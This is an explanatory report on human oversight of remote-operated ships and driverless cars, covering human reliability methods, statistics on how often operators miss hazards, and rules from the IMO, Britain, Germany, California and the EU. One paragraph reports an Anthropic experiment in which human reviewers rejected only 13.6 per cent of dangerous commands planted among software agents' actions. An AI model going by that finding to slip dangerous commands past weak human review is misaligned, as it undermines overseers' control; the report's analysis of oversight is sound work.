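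Ramos and colleagues describe several ways of making this adjustment. SPAR-H applies a multiplier for each of eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and how the work is organised. Phoenix uses a network of probabilities to represent how conditions influence errors. HCR relies mainly on the time a person needs to act, divided by the time available.

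Suppose a trained operator normally misdiagnoses one fault in 100. An analyst multiplies this rate by ten for a poor display and by two for stress, giving 20 per cent. But if the operator is stressed only because the display is poor, the analyst may have counted one problem twice, and the rate should be nearer 10 per cent. Assuming no shared failures, the ship would then have an unhandled hazard every 100,000 hours rather than every 50,000. Ramos and colleagues found that overlapping factors are among the main weaknesses in the literature.

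Most of the methods come from nuclear control rooms, and the factors that matter there may differ from those that matter in shore control centres. None of SPAR-H's eight factors is specifically about delayed information, boredom or watching six ships at once. An analyst could include delay under equipment design, but would have little evidence for choosing a multiplier. SPAR-H also treats information overload only as a cause of stress, while Phoenix has a separate factor for it. In 2018, Ramos and colleagues were still collecting candidate factors for shore control centres and had not proposed a set.

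Better data would help more than a better formula. The Trondheim ferry experiment measured takeovers directly, but had only about four people for each combination of conditions. A company would need to see an operator catch 29 hazards in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the operator misses fewer than one in ten, and 299 in a row to be as confident that the operator misses fewer than one in 100.

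If a hazard occurs every 10,000 hours, one ship running continuously would take about 33 years to encounter 29 hazards. A fleet of 100 ships would take four months, but every hazard the operators missed could cause an accident. Simulators are faster and safer, but people in them usually expect something to happen.

Human oversight is easier to test with software agents because a planted dangerous command need not do any damage. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, so reviewers like them would lengthen the time between dangerous commands that get through by only about 16 per cent. The result is discouraging, but safety arguments need figures of this kind, and none seems to exist for remote operators of ships or cars.

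### The rules and their status

A regulator could require companies to measure how well their remote operators perform. A weaker rule would require only that a responsible person be available or receive certain information.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in 2026. The code is not mandatory, covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and took effect on 1 July (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Work on a binding version should start in 2028 (SWZ|Maritime, *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships*, 2026), and that version should come into force on 1 January 2032 (Infomarine, *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*).

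The United Kingdom has passed a law on automated vehicles but has not yet set the detailed rules. Section 12 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government license operators of vehicles in which nobody aboard has to be able to take control. The published text still marks the section "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The government's call for evidence on how to implement the Act closed on 5 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. Its questions included how to regulate remote assistance and remote driving, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road*.

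Germany's remote-driving ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), came into force on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It applies only to people who steer a vehicle from outside. Germany has had separate rules since 2021 for people who advise vehicles that drive themselves.

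California updated its rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly (2026) describes this in a background paper as the most significant change since 2018. The United States seems to have no equivalent federal standard for remote assistants. Senator Markey (2026), who questioned the seven companies, found that they varied widely in their assistants' qualifications and their limits on delay, and asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

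Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the most general of these rules, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027. The Act also leaves most requirements for cars, ships' equipment and aircraft to separate laws, so Article 14 will apply directly to software that screens job applicants, for example, but not to most of the vehicles discussed here.

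| Rules | Person | Information | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO code | A responsible master, who may be ashore | General goals | Risk assessment |
| UK Act | A licensed operator | Not yet decided | Not yet decided for operators |
| German ordinance | One driver for each moving vehicle | Detailed requirements | Tests of equipment and checks on drivers |
| California | Qualified remote staff | A link to the vehicle | Safety case, incident data and a time limit for some calls |
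| US federal rules | No specific standard found | No specific standard found | Crash reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Someone able to intervene | Enough to understand and interpret the system | No required detection rate |

### A person in charge

Under the IMO code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Infomarine reports that the master should be aboard if anyone else is. For example, a master would need to be aboard while two technicians repaired a pump, but the ship could sail without a master aboard after they left.

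Putting one person in charge makes it clear who has to answer for an accident, but the MUNIN trials showed that it doesn't ensure that this person knows what is happening. Alexander and colleagues accept that a single responsible operator is convenient for lawyers and politicians, but warn that it can lead to "one operator, one site of blame" when several parts of the system may have contributed.

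The German ordinance treats the remote driver as the vehicle's driver. The driver must be at least 21, have held a suitable licence for three years, work for the vehicle's keeper and be physically in Germany. The driver may control only one vehicle at a time and must take a breath test for alcohol before their shift. Equipment at the workstation continuously checks that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves or ignores warnings to pay attention, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

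These checks rule out an empty chair and a sleeping driver, but they can't confirm that the driver understands the scene.

British operators may also have to work within the country. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended an operating centre in Great Britain to make inspection and enforcement easier. This justifies the requirement better than distance alone, since the assistant in the Austin case was in the same country as the car.

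California sets standards for the licences and training of remote drivers and assistants, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV changed its definitions of the two jobs to match those of the engineering body SAE after companies complained, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

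### What the operator has to receive

The German ordinance is by far the most specific about the information remote drivers must receive. Drivers of cars and vans must see at least 210 degrees from side to side, wide enough to include the kerb alongside, where the sense of speed is strongest. The picture must let them clearly identify still and moving objects, even in the dark. They must also hear the vehicle's surroundings, through sound that helps them tell where noises come from and that they cannot switch off. The controls must help them feel the braking pressure and steering resistance.

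The ordinance also limits latency. The time from capturing an image to displaying it, plus the time for a command to reach the vehicle's steering or brakes, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. Based on example figures from Kamtam and colleagues, this total would be about 0.15 to 0.24 seconds, so only some current systems would meet the limit.

A longer delay does not immediately end the drive. The workstation must alert the driver and display a reduced speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have done in 0.2 seconds. The formula is

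reduced speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds requires the vehicle to slow to 40 km/h. It then covers 2.8 metres during the delay, the same distance it would cover in 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h. If the delay is still too long at 40 km/h, the system must repeat the calculation. If the rule is read literally, the speed drops to 32 km/h, then 26, and so on until the connection improves or the vehicle is barely moving.

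The repeated reductions make the rule stricter than its first step suggests. This is useful because a long delay also makes steering unstable, however short the distance travelled. The driver must also see the current delay and the estimated stopping distance. The driver then knows how old the picture is, provided that the equipment measures the delay correctly.

Article 14 describes what overseers should be able to understand and do instead of specifying their screens. Overseers should understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output and be able to override or stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements come closer to the second level of situation awareness than a minimum field of view does, but they are harder to inspect, because a company must test its staff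 to show that they understand a display, whereas it can simply measure whether the display covers 210 degrees.

### What companies have to demonstrate

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper must submit a safety argument based on two international standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The first covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and the second covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, for instance when a camera can't distinguish a pedestrian from the background.

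Keepers must also check their remote drivers' competence regularly, by accompanying or recording real drives or by setting test drives in a simulator. They may not use a driver who fails. This is a performance requirement, but the provision sets no interval or pass mark for the checks. One company could test its drivers on hundreds of unexpected hazards, while another could watch them on a few uneventful journeys.

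The most useful requirement may be that each keeper must arrange independent research into how remote driving affects road safety and the drivers themselves, and into whether the ordinance's requirements make sense. This research has not produced final results yet. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle is registered, so reports on vehicles registered when the rules began would be due in December 2028, almost two years before the rules expire. If the researchers record missed hazards as well as crashes, their reports could provide some of the data that human reliability analysis lacks.

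California requires manufacturers to describe their safety case and explain how their evidence supports it, but not to submit all the evidence. The California DMV reasons that much of it is voluminous and highly technical. To check a claim that assistants rarely make mistakes, however, a regulator needs to know how many mistakes they made and how many requests they handled. The department can ask manufacturers about specific incidents, but this helps less with mistakes that nobody has reported.

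California has also stopped collecting reports of every "disengagement", in which a test driver or the system switches off automated driving. The department found that these reports offered little insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary interventions. It now collects reports of failures that keep the software from doing its part of the driving and force a test driver to take over, along with data on hard braking and stuck vehicles. These are probably better measures of the software, but an error like the one in Austin might not appear in any of them. The car there had no test driver and was not stuck, and nothing suggests that it braked hard. A police officer might have noticed the violation, and the new rules also allow citations for driverless cars.

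One California rule does set a time limit, requiring companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. This helps firefighters who need a car moved, and inspectors can easily measure it. But the limit applies only to answering the call, and the person who answers still has to find the car and understand what is in its way. The rule also depends on a firefighter noticing the problem first.

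Under the IMO code for ships, even training is partly discretionary. National authorities "may" consider the existing international training and watchkeeping standards for staff in a remote operations centre, Infomarine reports. In Britain, Shoosmiths expects that companies will have to show how they oversee vehicles and manage incidents, but the detailed regulations will determine what evidence is enough.

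None of these rules appears to require a company to state how often its remote operators miss a hazard. Regulators could ask for a similar figure for remote assistants without endangering anyone. A company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' normal work, so that the assistants couldn't tell which requests came from real cars. If they answered 299 randomly chosen test requests without a mistake, the company could be 95 per cent confident that their error rate on such requests was below 1 per cent. The scenes would have to include difficult ones, such as a school bus half hidden by traffic, and the company should report the results for these separately.

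### Stricter rules or less dependence on people

Markey favours stricter oversight of remote assistants. He accepts that they are not inherently unsafe and may provide important protection when a car is uncertain, but argues that they can introduce new risks without proper safeguards. He also argues that the companies' secrecy about interventions raises doubts about how autonomous the cars are. Robotaxis already depend on remote assistants, so there is a good case for setting standards now instead of waiting for cars that no longer need them.

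DSLV, a German freight and logistics association, welcomed remote driving but complained in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024) that the draft German ordinance was so bureaucratic and demanding that it would defeat its own purpose. The objection is unsurprising, since DSLV represents companies that would have to pay for compliance, but the association has a point about requirements that add cost without reducing the miss rate. By that standard, the wide view and the latency limit are easier to defend than the rule that drivers must be employees of the vehicle's keeper.

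The alternative is to design vehicles that stay safe even when nobody helps in time. British policy already tends toward this approach for the driving task. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes how the government distinguishes systems that can drive safely and legally without human monitoring from those that always need a driver in charge. Under this approach, a remote operator may still recover a stopped car or talk to its passengers, but the safety case does not rely on the operator to prevent a collision.

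For the ship in the example, this would mean improving the software until it met an unhandled hazard only once in 100,000 hours, instead of once in 10,000. The company would need about 300,000 hours without an unhandled hazard to be 95 per cent confident of this. Waiting for the 29 real hazards needed to test the supervisor would take about 290,000 hours. Relying on a person would therefore take about as long to justify from experience at sea, unless simulators or planted tests can supply convincing evidence.

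But software may not reach that standard, and stopping can cause other problems, as it did during San Francisco's power cut. Alexander and colleagues also argue that people contribute judgement that no procedure captures, especially when communicating with others. Their description of AI as nowhere near general intelligence is now badly dated, but someone may still need to arrange a tow if an autonomous ship loses power.

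The German ordinance combines the two approaches. It sets strict conditions for the remote driver, and it requires the vehicle to detect a lost connection, stop by itself without endangering others, and carry an emergency braking system separate from the one that brings it to a safe stop. This seems right for fast hazards, because a driver's qualifications don't help once the driver can no longer see the video feed.

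The credit an operator receives in a safety case should depend on how quickly hazards develop. The earlier 37 per cent miss rate might apply only to hazards that leave at least a minute to act, with operators unable to help with faster ones. In that case, if 95 per cent of a ship's hazards in open water are slow enough, the operator would extend the interval between unhandled hazards from 10,000 hours to about 25,000. If only 10 per cent of a car's hazards in traffic are slow enough, the same operator would extend it to about 10,700.
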